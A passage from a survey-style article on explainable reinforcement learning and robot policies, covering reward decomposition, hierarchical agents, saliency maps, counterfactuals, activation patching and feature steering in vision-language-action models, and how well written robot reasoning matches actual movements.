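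With ten or more reward types, a full list of differences is hard to take in, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a *minimal sufficient explanation*. Suppose a rocket fires its engine instead of doing nothing, and the differences are +6 for speed, +5 for distance from the landing pad, +2 for angle, −7 for fuel and −1 for leg contact. The smallest set of advantages that outweighs the total disadvantage of 8 is speed and distance, which add up to 11. The smallest set of disadvantages that makes both of them necessary is fuel, because neither speed nor distance alone outweighs a disadvantage of 7. The explanation therefore lists only speed, distance and fuel.

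These numbers are faithful in one important respect, because the agent used their sum to select the action. But they cover only what the designer put into the reward. They could show a gardener why a taxi went round the flower beds only if flower beds had a separate value. They also don't show why the network estimated −9 for the obstacle. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) cites a user study in which the method helped participants.

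### Parts that do not match the agent's future

The parts can choose the action and still be wrong about what will happen next. An older method, HRA, trains each part as if that part alone will make all later decisions. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every part on the assumption that the next action will be a⁺, the one with the best total:

Q_c(s, a) moves toward r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺)

Here r_c is the reward of type c that the agent has just received, and s′ is the state it has reached. They proved that when the agent stores its values in a table, this update converges to the correct value for every part. They had no such proof for neural networks, so they checked those by experiment.

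Their test was a grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure, small enough to calculate the true value of every part exactly. The parts learned with their method ended up with almost no error, while HRA's remained far from the true values. In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent drove into a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure ends the episode, and the itemised values showed that HRA had calculated the value of gold as if the agent could still go and collect it by putting off the treasure, which the agent never did.

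That explanation can help an engineer find a bug because it gives the real cause of the behaviour, even though its prediction about the future is wrong. The same kind of chart revealed two problems in Lunar Lander, a simulated rocket landing, that a single total would have hidden. First, *shaping rewards*, which designers add to speed up learning, dominated the agent's decisions even near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. Second, the HRA agent gave large positive values to types of reward that can only be negative. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights.

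### One step, two possible goals

The robot and its obstacle are a simplified version of an experiment by Rietz and colleagues, whose work Saulières described as explaining both the plan and the action. Their simulated robot moves through an arena 12 metres square in steps of 25 centimetres north, south, east or west. It must visit two places, one on the left and one on the right, in either order. An obstacle affects mainly the drive to the left. At each step, the navigation part of the reward subtracts 10 plus the distance to each unvisited place, and the obstacle part is a penalty that grows as the robot gets closer to the obstacle.

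Rietz and colleagues trained a flat agent and a hierarchical agent. The flat agent has one policy with two action values, one for navigation and one for the obstacle. The hierarchical agent has a high-level policy that picks one of 121 points in the arena as the next goal, and a low-level policy, split into the same two parts, that drives to that point. Both agents learned to succeed every time.

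In the first test, the flat agent was exactly halfway between the two places and had visited neither. It slightly preferred east to west, and the obstacle values were very small. The agent may have been heading to the right-hand place, in which case the obstacle didn't matter. But it might also have been about to take one step east and then turn back for the left-hand place, in which case an observer would want the obstacle to count for more. The values do not show which the agent will do, so an observer cannot tell whether to step in.

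Then they edited the state so that the right-hand place counted as visited. The robot had not moved, but the obstacle values rose noticeably and the robot now chose south. Even an observer who works out that the robot must be heading left cannot tell from the values why it chose south over north or west.

For the hierarchical agent, they compared two states that differed only in the position of the goal. With the goal beyond the obstacle, the best action was south, because it avoided the larger obstacle penalties. With the goal on the other side, the best action was east, because south's small advantage on the obstacle did not make up for its disadvantage on navigation. The obstacle value of a step east was ten times as large in the first state as in the second, although the step ends in the same position. Making sense of that difference requires knowing the goal as well as the values.

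Explaining the step south takes both the goal and the itemised values. The goal alone is not enough, because the marker on the map would show the same point beyond the obstacle even if the robot drove straight at the obstacle. The choice of goal remains unexplained. A neural network picks the goal points, and its reward in this experiment was a single number, so its choice of one point over another cannot be itemised.

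### The policy behind the values

Rietz and colleagues then criticise the kind of explanation they have just built. An action value depends on the policy the agent follows afterwards, which an observer does not know. If the obstacle lies in the way and its value is close to zero, the robot may have learned to steer clear of it, or it may not yet have learned that the obstacle brings a penalty. The chart looks the same in both cases. An observer has to assume that the policy is optimal, and even then doesn't know what the optimal values would be.

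Rietz and colleagues also found that the low-level policy's values for six states kept changing drastically during training, long after the agent's success rate had come close to 100%. Stopping training at a different time might have produced an equally capable robot with a different explanation for the same step. Goals help a little because they shorten the future period that a value has to cover, but Rietz and colleagues do not present them as a solution.

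All of this evidence comes from one arena, two agents and a few states that the researchers picked and interpreted themselves. They did not run a user study, which they call their most important future work. The evidence is still enough for the negative conclusion, because one clear counterexample refutes the general claim that a one-step explanation is sufficient. The simplicity of the arena makes the counterexample stronger, since a complicated task can't be the cause of the confusion. The case also proves that an agent with explanations at both levels can be built.

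The case cannot show how often one-step explanations mislead, whether a goal would still remove the ambiguity with ten kinds of reward instead of two, or whether an observer with both explanations would spot a faulty robot any sooner. The researchers designed the hierarchy and the split of the reward by hand, so the case also does not show that either would be easy to find for a harder task.

### Explaining the grasp and leaving out the movement

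Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, define an action as a whole grasp or landing at a chosen point, and explain these instead of individual movements, which can be ambiguous. If a robot moves its gripper left and there are several objects on the left, an observer cannot tell from the movement which one it is reaching for. They argue that a person may want to know why a robot picked a plate instead of a bowl, but probably not how its arm got there.

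In one of two simulated tasks, an arm with a suction cup has to pick up cubes, leave bowls alone, and prefer colours in a fixed order from red (lowest) to purple (highest). One network gives every pixel of the camera image a value for shape, another gives it a value for colour, and the arm grasps at the pixel with the highest total. In one scene it chose a blue cube with a total of 1.073 over a red cube with 0.762. The blue cube's colour value was 0.540 higher than the red cube's, and its shape value was 0.229 lower. The system shows such differences as bar charts and fixed sentences, and ChatGPT answers questions about them.

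The same scene shows how such an explanation can go wrong. Another candidate pixel, also on a blue cube, had a total of 1.003, and the chosen pixel scored higher mainly on shape, by 0.090. Both pixels are on cubes, so a better shape is very unlikely to be the real difference. The network's estimate may be slightly off, or the gap may reflect something about the grip that neither "colour" nor "shape" covers. When several objects have identical properties, Lu and colleagues accept the agent's choice.

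They did not check the explanations against true values. Splitting the reward did not hurt performance. The agent with the split reward made about 91% correct choices in the grasping task, against 88% for an ordinary agent, and both made 90% in the landing task. They conclude from this that the explanations are reliable "to a certain extent". Performance is a weak test of reliability, because in Rietz and colleagues' arena the success rate was near 100% while the values were still changing.

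In these two tasks, the explanation loses nothing by leaving out the movements, because a built-in routine carries out the grasp or the landing and there is no learned low-level policy to explain. In a system such as SkillTree, where a network produces the movements, leaving them out would omit the part that most needs explaining.

### Success rates counted during training

Probabilities are easier for most people to understand than action values. Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario*, calculate them by counting. During training, the program records every time the agent takes action a in state s, and how many of those times belong to an episode that reached its goal:

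P(s, a) = successful uses of a in s / all uses of a in s

The agent is a spaceship on a ten-by-ten grid. Its three subtasks are to get out of a corner surrounded by black holes, collect a shield, and then reach a wormhole. Each subtask has its own table of probabilities. To explain why the ship did not go left from one of the squares in the corner, the system can report that left had a 25% probability of escaping the black holes and down had 60%. This explains a single action and also identifies the current subtask, which most of the systems with readable plans cannot do.

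The 60% measures how often the ship escaped when its moves were mostly random, however, so a passenger who took it as the current chance of survival would be needlessly alarmed. The learning method makes some moves at random, and its setting of 0.7 normally means seven random moves in ten. Once trained, the ship moves down twice from that square and escapes every time, because moves on this grid always have their intended effect.

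The agent chooses actions using a neural network's action values, not the success probabilities, and Muñoz and colleagues do not report how often the two agree. If the network preferred a move with a lower success rate, the answer would have to be "I went left although down works more often", which does not explain the choice.

They also estimated the probability that the whole mission succeeds by averaging the three tables. Averaging is wrong here because all three subtasks must succeed. If the subtasks succeed independently with probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, the chance of completing the mission is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 43%, while the average is 77%. Muñoz and colleagues describe the work as a first approximation in a simple scenario, and it shows that the counting can be done separately for each subtask.

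### Facts from a text game

Text adventures describe everything in words, so explanations don't require naming pixels or joint angles. *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) presents HEX-RL, an agent for games such as Zork. As the agent explores, a language model answers questions like "What am I carrying?", and the system stores the answers as a graph of facts, such as "egg, is, interactable". The policy network gives each fact an *attention weight*, a number that controls how much the fact contributes to the network's summary of the state. To explain an action, the system turns the facts with the largest weights into sentences.

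When the agent takes an egg from a nest, the explanation is "egg is interactable". This is true and may well have affected the decision, but it would explain opening or throwing the egg equally well.

A second kind of explanation covers a longer stretch of play. For example, when the agent climbs a tree, the system adds that the agent needs to do this to take the egg. It finds such links by searching hundreds of recorded games for steps that regularly depend on earlier ones. It keeps the links that a language model trained on human play would predict, then narrows these to links that share an object or a place, or that have a large effect on the score.

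Peng and colleagues showed 40 participants pairs of explanations for the same action, one based on the facts and one made of phrases picked from the game's text. Most said the explanation based on the facts inspired more confidence, sounded more human and made the choice easier to understand. Participants also rated the longer explanations above the step-by-step ones for making the agent's goals clear. The agent played about as well as comparable agents on nine games.

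The reported experiments measure game scores and people's ratings, so they don't test whether the explanations are faithful. One such test would be to delete "egg is interactable" from the graph and check whether the agent still takes the egg. The language-model filter is especially worrying because it favours steps that a human player would have taken. Participants found the explanations more understandable with the filter, but a filter that removed the agent's stranger reasons and kept the familiar ones would have the same effect.

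### Saliency maps and the stories people add

A *saliency map* is a heatmap over the agent's input image. One way to make it is to blur a small region, run the network again and measure how much the output changes. Another is to calculate the output's *gradient*, meaning how strongly it responds to a tiny change in each pixel. The map shows only where in the image a change would affect the network's output.

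*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing agents that relied on saliency maps. Forty of these claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, such as that it had recognised a certain object. Only three of the 46 came with any further experiment.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such stories using versions of Atari games in which they could change the state of the game itself:

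- In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. The map lights up around a gap in the wall, and the popular story is that the agent has learned to aim at such tunnels. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the bright patch became weaker or stronger depending on where the tunnel was. The agent had not learned a general rule about tunnels.
- In Amidar, a maze game, the map lights up over the displayed score. They reset the score, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. The agent played worse, to different degrees, while the brightness over the score hardly changed.
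- Also in Amidar, enemies near the player seemed brighter. Measurement showed almost no relation between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies made almost no difference.

The maps may have been accurate about the pixels in all three cases. The errors were in the claims people added, such as "it aims at tunnels", which a saliency map cannot contradict. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses and experiments to test them. They studied one kind of agent and two games, but that is enough to show that the usual inference can fail.

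A saliency map also omits the current subtask. Rietz and colleagues point out that different pedestrians matter to a car at a junction depending on which way it is about to turn.

### Shapley values and counterfactuals

*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, divide the credit for an outcome among the inputs that produced it. In the earlier example of the step south, suppose the network goes south 25% of the time when given neither the goal's position nor the obstacle's, 20% when given only the goal's, 35% when given only the obstacle's, and 80% when given both (these probabilities are invented). The obstacle's position adds 10 points if it is added first (35 − 25) and 60 if it is added second (80 − 20), so its Shapley value is the average, 35. The goal's position adds −5 or 45, which averages 20. The two values sum to 55 points, the full rise from 25% to 80%.

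Shapley values always add up to the difference between the network's output and a baseline, which makes the method attractive, but averaging hides how the inputs combine to produce a decision. Suppose a robot goes south because an obstacle is between it and its goal. Neither the obstacle's position nor the goal's position matters much alone, and a list showing "obstacle 35, goal 20" leaves out the relation between them. Computing the values also requires deciding how to treat an input as unknown to the network. In practice, software replaces the input with values from other states, which can produce situations that never occur.

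A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the state that would have led to a different action. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, point out that such explanations can answer "why not west?", which importance scores such as Shapley values cannot. They are also much easier to trust, because the software runs the policy on the altered state and keeps the change only if the action changes. The explanation is therefore true of the policy, though it may not be informative. "If the obstacle were a metre further north" is helpful, but a change to a seemingly irrelevant joint angle might be equally correct and still confuse readers. For video games, drawing the altered screen is a further problem.

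A counterfactual explanation of a hierarchical agent's action can alter the agent's subtask, among other things. For example, "If the goal had been to the east, the robot would have gone east" is a counterfactual about both the plan and the action.

### Testing explanations against the policy

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the common test of whether an explanation is faithful. Researchers remove the pixels or features that the explanation marks as important and measure how far the agent's performance falls, with a bigger fall counting as higher fidelity. This test has the same weakness that Atrey and colleagues found in saliency maps. A screen with a blurred patch could never occur in the game, so the agent may play badly either because the feature mattered or because the picture is unfamiliar.

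When an explanation consists of values, researchers can compare them with the agent's own. *xSRL* (2024) does this for explanations that estimate task value and risk separately. Among the agents with an added safety mechanism, the lowest error on risk was 33.2% on a normalised scale, so even the best of these risk estimates were rough. A good match would show only that the explanation reproduces the agent's estimates, which can be wrong, as HRA's were.

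Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari console in software to create a test case whose inner workings are completely known. Their version matches the memory and screen of a standard emulator exactly on all 64 games, and gradients can pass through it. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the cannon, but the ordinary gradient from the joystick to the screen is exactly zero because the cannon's position is a whole number and cannot change by a tiny amount. A heatmap built on that gradient would wrongly show that the joystick has no effect. With a smoothed version of the position, the whole effect correctly appeared on the cannon. So far, Maier and colleagues have checked only the console itself, and have not yet used it to compare explanation methods or to examine a trained agent.

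Kim and colleagues test whether an explanation can be used to predict what the policy will do. They train three agents for Crafter, an open-world game about gathering materials and making tools. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items, and one avoids attacking monsters. A language model explains the agents' decisions, with access to Shapley values, counterfactuals, summaries of past play and a tool for editing the state. To score an explanation, another copy of the model derives five predictions from it, each of the form "if the state changed like this, the agent would do that". A program then makes each change, runs the agent and counts the correct predictions.

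| How the explanation was made | Correct predictions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools | 0.17–0.18 | 0.99 |
| The same, asked to reflect on its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| The same, testing each claim on the agent | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The fluent explanations were mostly wrong about the agent, and access to the tools barely helped. Breaking the draft into separate claims, editing the state to test the doubtful ones, and dropping those that failed raised the score on questions that began with "why" from 0.13 to 0.54.

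Even with testing, more than half of the predictions failed. The score also depends on the model that writes the predictions, and an explanation that makes a few simple claims gets easier tests than an ambitious one. Kim and colleagues used 41 scenarios from a single game and language models from a single family, and did not test whether the explanations helped people predict the agents' behavior.

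Still, this standard is stricter than the one most of the other methods here have been held to, and it could be applied fairly easily to a two-level agent. For example, the explanation "It went south because the obstacle is between it and the goal" implies that the agent would take a different step if the goal moved. Rietz and colleagues moved the goal once, and the prediction held. Their simulator has 121 possible goals, and a program could test the prediction with all of them from thousands of positions.

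## Interventions inside robot policies: does the stated instruction control the movement?

Moving a goal and checking the agent's next step tests an explanation from outside the network. Robotics researchers have also changed the numbers inside the network while the robot is working.

Most of this research uses *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "turn on the stove", and output robot movements. Developers usually start with a network trained on images and text from the internet, then train it to copy recorded robot movements, as Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. Most of these models therefore learn by imitation, although developers sometimes add reinforcement learning at the end. A model that only imitates never learns action values, so reward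 decomposition can't be applied to it. These models are still relevant to the gap between plans and actions, because they too have a human-readable layer, the instruction, above a network that people can't read.

The designs differ in what passes between the two layers. *RoboThink* (2026) describes layered robots in which a high-level model writes instructions and passes nothing else to the low-level policy. DeepThinkVLA, a model for robot arms, writes a few sentences of reasoning before every ten movements and computes the movements from that text, the images and the instruction. *MolmoAct* (2025) presents a model whose middle layer decodes into a depth map and a planned path drawn on the camera image. Other designs pass on a vector that people can't read. In π0.5, from Physical Intelligence, and GR00T, from NVIDIA, a separate action network produces the movements and receives the scene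 and the typed instruction only as lists of numbers.

### Changing one thing and watching the arm

Suppose a robot receives the instruction "turn on the stove" and reaches for the stove. The instruction may have caused the movement, or the robot may have learned to reach for that spot whenever it sees this kitchen, regardless of the instruction. As with the game-playing agent whose panel displayed "go to the key", watching cannot show which explanation is right, so a researcher changes the instruction, or a signal inside the network, and checks whether the movement changes.

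*Activation patching* does this inside the network. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, use it in this form:

1. Run the network with the correct instruction and save its activations, the numbers that each layer computes.
2. Run it again with an altered instruction and measure how far the output is from the correct movement.
3. Repeat the altered run, but at one layer replace the activations with the saved ones.
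4. Measure the output again. If the error changes a lot, that layer carries information from the instruction that affects the movement.

This is the same kind of swap as the interchange intervention in causal abstraction, but it doesn't require writing down a high-level model first.

### Playing one task's signals into another scene

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, extended patching to whole episodes. They recorded a model's activations while it carried out task A. Then they put the robot in scene B, gave it the instruction for task B, and replaced its activations at every step with those recorded during A. If the recorded activations represented a goal such as "pick up the cup", the arm might move toward a cup in the new scene. If they represented a path through space, the arm would repeat its path from A.

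With π0.5, the arm repeated A's movements in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes and completed task B in only 2.6%. With random activations of the same strength, its movements were closer to A's than to B's in 45.5% of 200 episodes, about what chance would produce.

The 99.6% is less surprising given the location of the injection. Grant and colleagues overwrote the last two of the action network's 18 layers (16 and 17, numbered from 0), and the robot's commands come out of the last one. Overwriting both at every step is close to playing back a recording of the commands. The result therefore shows that these late layers carry a movement and not a description of the goal, but it gives little evidence about the earlier layers.

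The rate also depends on the model and the measure. It was 52.1% on SmolVLA, a much smaller model, and 57.0% on GR00T. For GR00T, it fell to 6.7% when the researchers compared the gripper's speed and direction instead of the commands. The main measure leaves out steps where the command was about equally similar to both tasks. This hardly matters for π0.5, but such ties made up 60% of the steps on another model.

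Grant and colleagues repeated the test with π0.5 on a physical arm. The two tasks were putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking one block on another.

| Condition | Told to move the toy, signals from stacking | Told to stack, signals from moving the toy |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded signals injected | 26 of 26 did the recorded task | 18 of 26 did the recorded task |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
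| Random signals of equal strength | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

Then they moved the object from the recorded task by 10 to 15 centimetres. When they injected the recorded signals, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. It picked up the wrong block if one was there and otherwise closed on empty air. Without injection, the arm went to the object's new position. So the policy as a whole can follow an object, but by the last layers it represents the target as a location rather than an object.

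The choice of goal seems to happen in a different part of the model from the control of movement. In SmolVLA, injecting A's signals into the action network sent the arm toward A's path 78.6% of the time. Injecting them into the vision-language part did so 25.6% of the time and tended to make the robot stall. In four of the five models tested, editing activations at the position of the instruction made the robot pursue the right goal without any instruction. This split between choosing a goal and controlling movement resembles the one between the two policies of a hierarchical agent.

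### With and without the words

The simplest intervention is to delete the instruction. Grant and colleagues did this on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. In one group of tasks, each task has its own scene, so a policy can identify the task from the scene. In another, ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them.

| Model | Tasks | Success with the instruction | Success without it |
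|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Own scene | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| π0.5 | Shared scene | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Own scene | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Shared scene | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| SmolVLA | Own scene | 89.2% | 0.0% |

OpenVLA-OFT barely needed the instruction when the scene was enough to identify the task. In such cases, saying that it picked up the soup because it was instructed to would sound right but be mostly false.

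A robot policy may respond to the words of an instruction without following their meaning. When Grant and colleagues put "do not" in front of the instruction, π0.5 still completed the task in 29 of 30 episodes, compared with 26 of 30 with the ordinary instruction. A simple classifier could identify the kind of prompt from the network's late layers with over 99% accuracy. The network therefore contained information about the prompt, but the movement did not depend on it in the way a person would expect.

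Wulff and Cangelosi looked for subtler effects by altering the instructions for 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations. They replaced words with synonyms or more general terms ("fruit" for "apple"), reversed directions ("left" for "right"), named an object that was not in the scene, or deleted the instruction. Reversing directions and deleting the instruction had the largest effects on π0.5 and GR00T. Naming an absent object had little effect, and on GR00T it had about the same effect as using a synonym.

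That last result counts against treating the instruction as an explanation of the robot's movement. A robot told to pick up an object that isn't there should stop, search or do something else, but these models' predicted movements hardly changed.

The sensitivity to direction words is harder to interpret. The researchers compared every output with the original demonstration. If the instruction changes from "the left plate" to "the right plate", the robot should depart from the demonstration if it understands the new instruction, but it would also do so if the change merely disrupted it. As they point out, the experiment shows that language influences the action, but not that the model interprets the language correctly.

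Patching every layer takes a lot of compute, so Wulff and Cangelosi first used *attribution patching*, which estimates the effects from gradients, and then checked some layers with real patches. On GR00T, the estimates and the real effects had a correlation of 0.946. On π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, and for reversed directions the two methods gave effects of opposite sign, so the layer-by-layer results for π0.5 are much less reliable.

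### When the robot writes down its reasons

*Do What You Say* (2025) uses the term "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap" for the mismatch between the reasoning a model writes before it moves and the physical outcome of its movements. Because of this mismatch, the written reasoning may not provide the action-level explanation that a plan leaves out, even though it seems to.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, measured how often the gripper in DeepThinkVLA moved as the model's text stated. About 81% of the texts stated an intention to grasp or release something. Over the ten steps after each of these texts, the gripper moved as stated 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time, and did not move noticeably in the remaining 76.1%. Some of the cases without movement may be consistent with the text, since an arm that is still approaching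 a cup can truthfully "intend to grasp" it. The opposite movements are harder to reconcile with the text. When the text was about releasing an object, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

A second network then improved the text by monitoring DeepThinkVLA's reasoning as the model wrote it and steering it away from likely errors. The share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task success did not improve, going from 78.9% to 78.3%.

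In a further test, they replaced the text altogether and ran the same 100 episodes each time:

| Text given to the action part of the network | Task success | Gripper commands that changed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning | 86% | – |
| Correct reasoning | 89% | 19.1% |
| Own reasoning with "grasp" and "release" reversed | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| No text | 91% | 18.6% |

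With 100 episodes, the differences in success are within the noise. The last column shows that changing the text did change the movements, so the text is one of their causes. But reversing the text's meaning changed the gripper's commands no more than deleting the text did, so a text can affect an action without being the reason for it.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, got a very different result from the same model. They used the ten tasks that share one scene and swapped the names of objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both, so "turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box". Each row of the table covers 600 episodes.

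| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

The last two rows differ only in the reasoning text. Correct text raised success by 47.8 percentage points, with gains on all ten tasks, even though the instruction was still wrong. In that condition, only the text named the original goal, so the movements must have depended on its information about objects.

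The two studies are compatible if the text matters mainly when it supplies something the robot can't get elsewhere. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction correct, so the reasoning mostly repeated information that the network already had. Trinh and colleagues also found that wrong object names in the reasoning lowered performance by 19.3 points in the shared scene, but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points in the other three groups of tasks. The kind of statement matters too. The text was a poor guide to whether the gripper should open now, which is closer to an action-level fact than to a plan-level one, such as which object the robot should go to.

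The repair was also weaker than Trinh and colleagues had predicted before the experiment. They expected correct reasoning to bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but it fell 38 points short. They did not test the wrong instruction with no reasoning, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from supplying correct text and how much from removing wrong text.

Written reasoning does affect movement in at least one model, the driving model Alpamayo 1.5, which Karnik and colleagues also tested. In one scene it wrote that it could proceed because the light was green, although the arrow for its own turn was yellow. When they replaced this with a correct text about stopping, the planned path slowed toward a stop. On 300 difficult simulated drives, steering the reasoning toward correct statements cut the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7%. So whether a robot's text explains its movement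 has to be tested for each model, and possibly for each kind of statement.

It is easier to check that a robot's text and movement are consistent than to test whether the text controls the movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves a robot's performance from reasoning that is faithful. It treats a driving model's output as a chain from the scene to a description, a justification, a manoeuvre and a path. Each link must be consistent with the one before it if each produces the next, but the links could also be consistent if the network computed the path without using the text. Only an intervention, such as changing the written manoeuvre from "keep lane" to "turn right", can rule that out.

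Since such interventions are impractical as a training signal, Foutter and colleagues rewarded a model for consistency instead. They tested it on 66 road scenes to which an image generator had added hazards such as a fire or a falling cyclist. The model mentioned the hazard and responded to it for that reason in 7.6% of scenes, against 4.6% for Alpamayo. That is a difference of about two scenes (five against three), though they describe it as a 1.6-fold improvement. One comparison model generated text saying it should slow down for the cyclist but then sped up.

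### Neurons and features that move an arm

When the link between layers of the hierarchy is a vector, there is no text to edit, so researchers have to find meaningful parts inside the network. Häon and colleagues started with single neurons. In certain network layers, each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the network's running total. Comparing these vectors with the model's vocabulary shows which words each one makes most likely. The researchers selected groups of neurons whose top words related to "fast", "slow", "high" or "low", and held their activations at a fixed value while the robot worked.

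In simulation, steering the "fast" groups of neurons moved the arm 27.7% further on average than steering the "slow" groups. On a physical arm, the "low" group produced the lowest paths. In the speed test on that arm, the arm carried out only the unmodified commands, and the researchers compared the movements the steered network would have made. The "slow" group produced the smallest of these predicted movements. The "high" and "fast" groups made little difference, possibly because the arm's normal movement was already high and fast. Randomly chosen neurons also had little effect, and adding words such as "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering the neurons.

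A single neuron can take part in several unrelated computations. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few items from a long list:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Here h is the list of activations, b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction called a *feature*, and each z is that feature's current strength. Training forces nearly all the z's to be zero. For one layer of OpenVLA, the autoencoder has 32,768 features for 4,096 activations, and about 64 features are active at a time. Multiplying one feature's strength by a number α adds (α − 1)zd to the activations and changes nothing else. Setting α = 0 switches the feature off, and α = 1.5 makes it 50% stronger.

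Researchers often name a feature in a language model by looking at the texts that activate it. A robot's outputs are movements, so Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, look at events instead. Their method finds the moments when the gripper's path changes, groups similar ones, such as approaches, grasps and releases, and ranks features by how sharply their activation rises or falls at those moments. Jin and colleagues then switch off the top features one at a time and let the robot try the task.

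The effect of switching off a feature differed greatly between networks. In OpenVLA, switching off a top-ranked feature cut success from 68.0% to 48.8% on average, while switching off random features made no real difference. In the vision-language part of π0.5, switching off any single feature had little effect. In its action network, switching off a top-ranked feature usually reduced success to almost nothing, but so did switching off features that were very active throughout the task. The collapse therefore does not show that the ranking had found features specific to an event.

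Scaling a feature gently worked better. On two tasks that involve lifting a bowl, multiplying a single feature by 1.5, a different one for each task, made the arm lift the bowl 6.1 and 7.2 centimetres higher, and every attempt succeeded. One feature came from the event ranking, and the other, number 948, came from the random sample included for comparison.

### From a cause to an explanation

If changing a signal changes the movement while everything else stays fixed, the signal is a cause of the movement in that situation. Heatmaps and fluent summaries can't establish this. Intervention experiments need random changes of the same size as a control, because almost any large disturbance will make a robot fail.

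A failed intervention proves much less than a successful one. Grant and colleagues found that switching off one feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of cases, depending on the model, probably because several features carry the same information. A feature can therefore help cause a movement even if removing it leaves the movement unchanged.

Successful interventions can also put the network into states it would never reach on its own. In the cross-task experiment, only 0.4% of the activations injected into one layer fell within the range that covers 95% of natural ones. The random signals were at least as far outside that range and did not reproduce task A, so being outside it isn't enough to explain the result. Still, the experiment shows how the arm moves when activations are injected, and the network may normally produce movements in a different way.

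Even a well-established cause may not explain why a robot arm moved as it did. Suppose a robot lifts a bowl so high that it hits a shelf, and an engineer finds that feature 948 was unusually strong. She can turn it down, which is useful, but she doesn't know what the feature stands for, what in the scene made it strong, or what else will change. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of individual features remains unclear. Their readable labels, such as "grasp", describe groups of events, not the features themselves. When they switched off features selected for one task, performance on other tasks fell almost as much, which suggests that many of the features help move the arm across tasks.

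Labelling a group of neurons helps only if the label is accurate. Häon and colleagues warn that a group labelled "slow" can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a direction that means "up" in one context may behave differently in another. An engineer who saw the label "slow" might think the robot was being careful around a person when it was actually stuck.

An explanation of the high lift would have to link the feature to something in the scene. For example, the engineer might learn that the feature becomes strong when a tall object stands between the bowl and its destination, and that the arm stays low when someone removes the object. Using the methods in these studies, an experimenter could remove the object, check whether the feature weakens, and then restore the feature's strength to see whether the arm rises again with nothing in its path. The studies of features mostly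 test how features affect the arm, but answering the engineer's question would require testing how the scene affects the feature.

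## Experiments with people: which level of explanation helps

An accurate explanation of an agent can still be useless to the person who reads it. Testing whether it helps requires experiments with people, and the results depend heavily on the tasks researchers give them.

### What counts as understanding

In the most demanding test, people see a situation and predict what the agent will do next. Participants in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) did this for a Pacman agent, using maps of the objects that influenced it. This test also suits action-level explanations best, because someone who knows why the explorer jumped should have some idea of when it will jump again.

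Some researchers ask people to pick the better of two agents. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), 31 students watched two agents play Breakout, one of which relied on extra hint pixels on the screen. Without saliency maps, 67.7% thought this agent was watching the ball. With the maps, the same percentage correctly named the hint pixels, and 58.1% picked the other agent as more robust. Every student watched the videos without maps first, so part of the improvement may come from seeing the games twice.

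People can also describe an agent in their own words or by ranking the rewards it prioritizes. The easiest measure to collect is a rating of how useful an explanation is or how trustworthy an agent seems.

Ratings and predictions can disagree because ratings reflect much besides understanding. Kopecka, Such and Luck, in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, had 468 people rate explanations of a household robot's actions. Those who felt more positive about the robot rated every kind of explanation higher, including one that only restated the action. Fluency can also raise ratings, as with the fluent but mostly wrong explanations of the Crafter agents, because readers who never have to make a prediction have no way to notice the errors.

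Conversely, a person using a simple rule of thumb may predict an agent's moves correctly without knowing anything about how it decides.

### Reward bars and saliency maps

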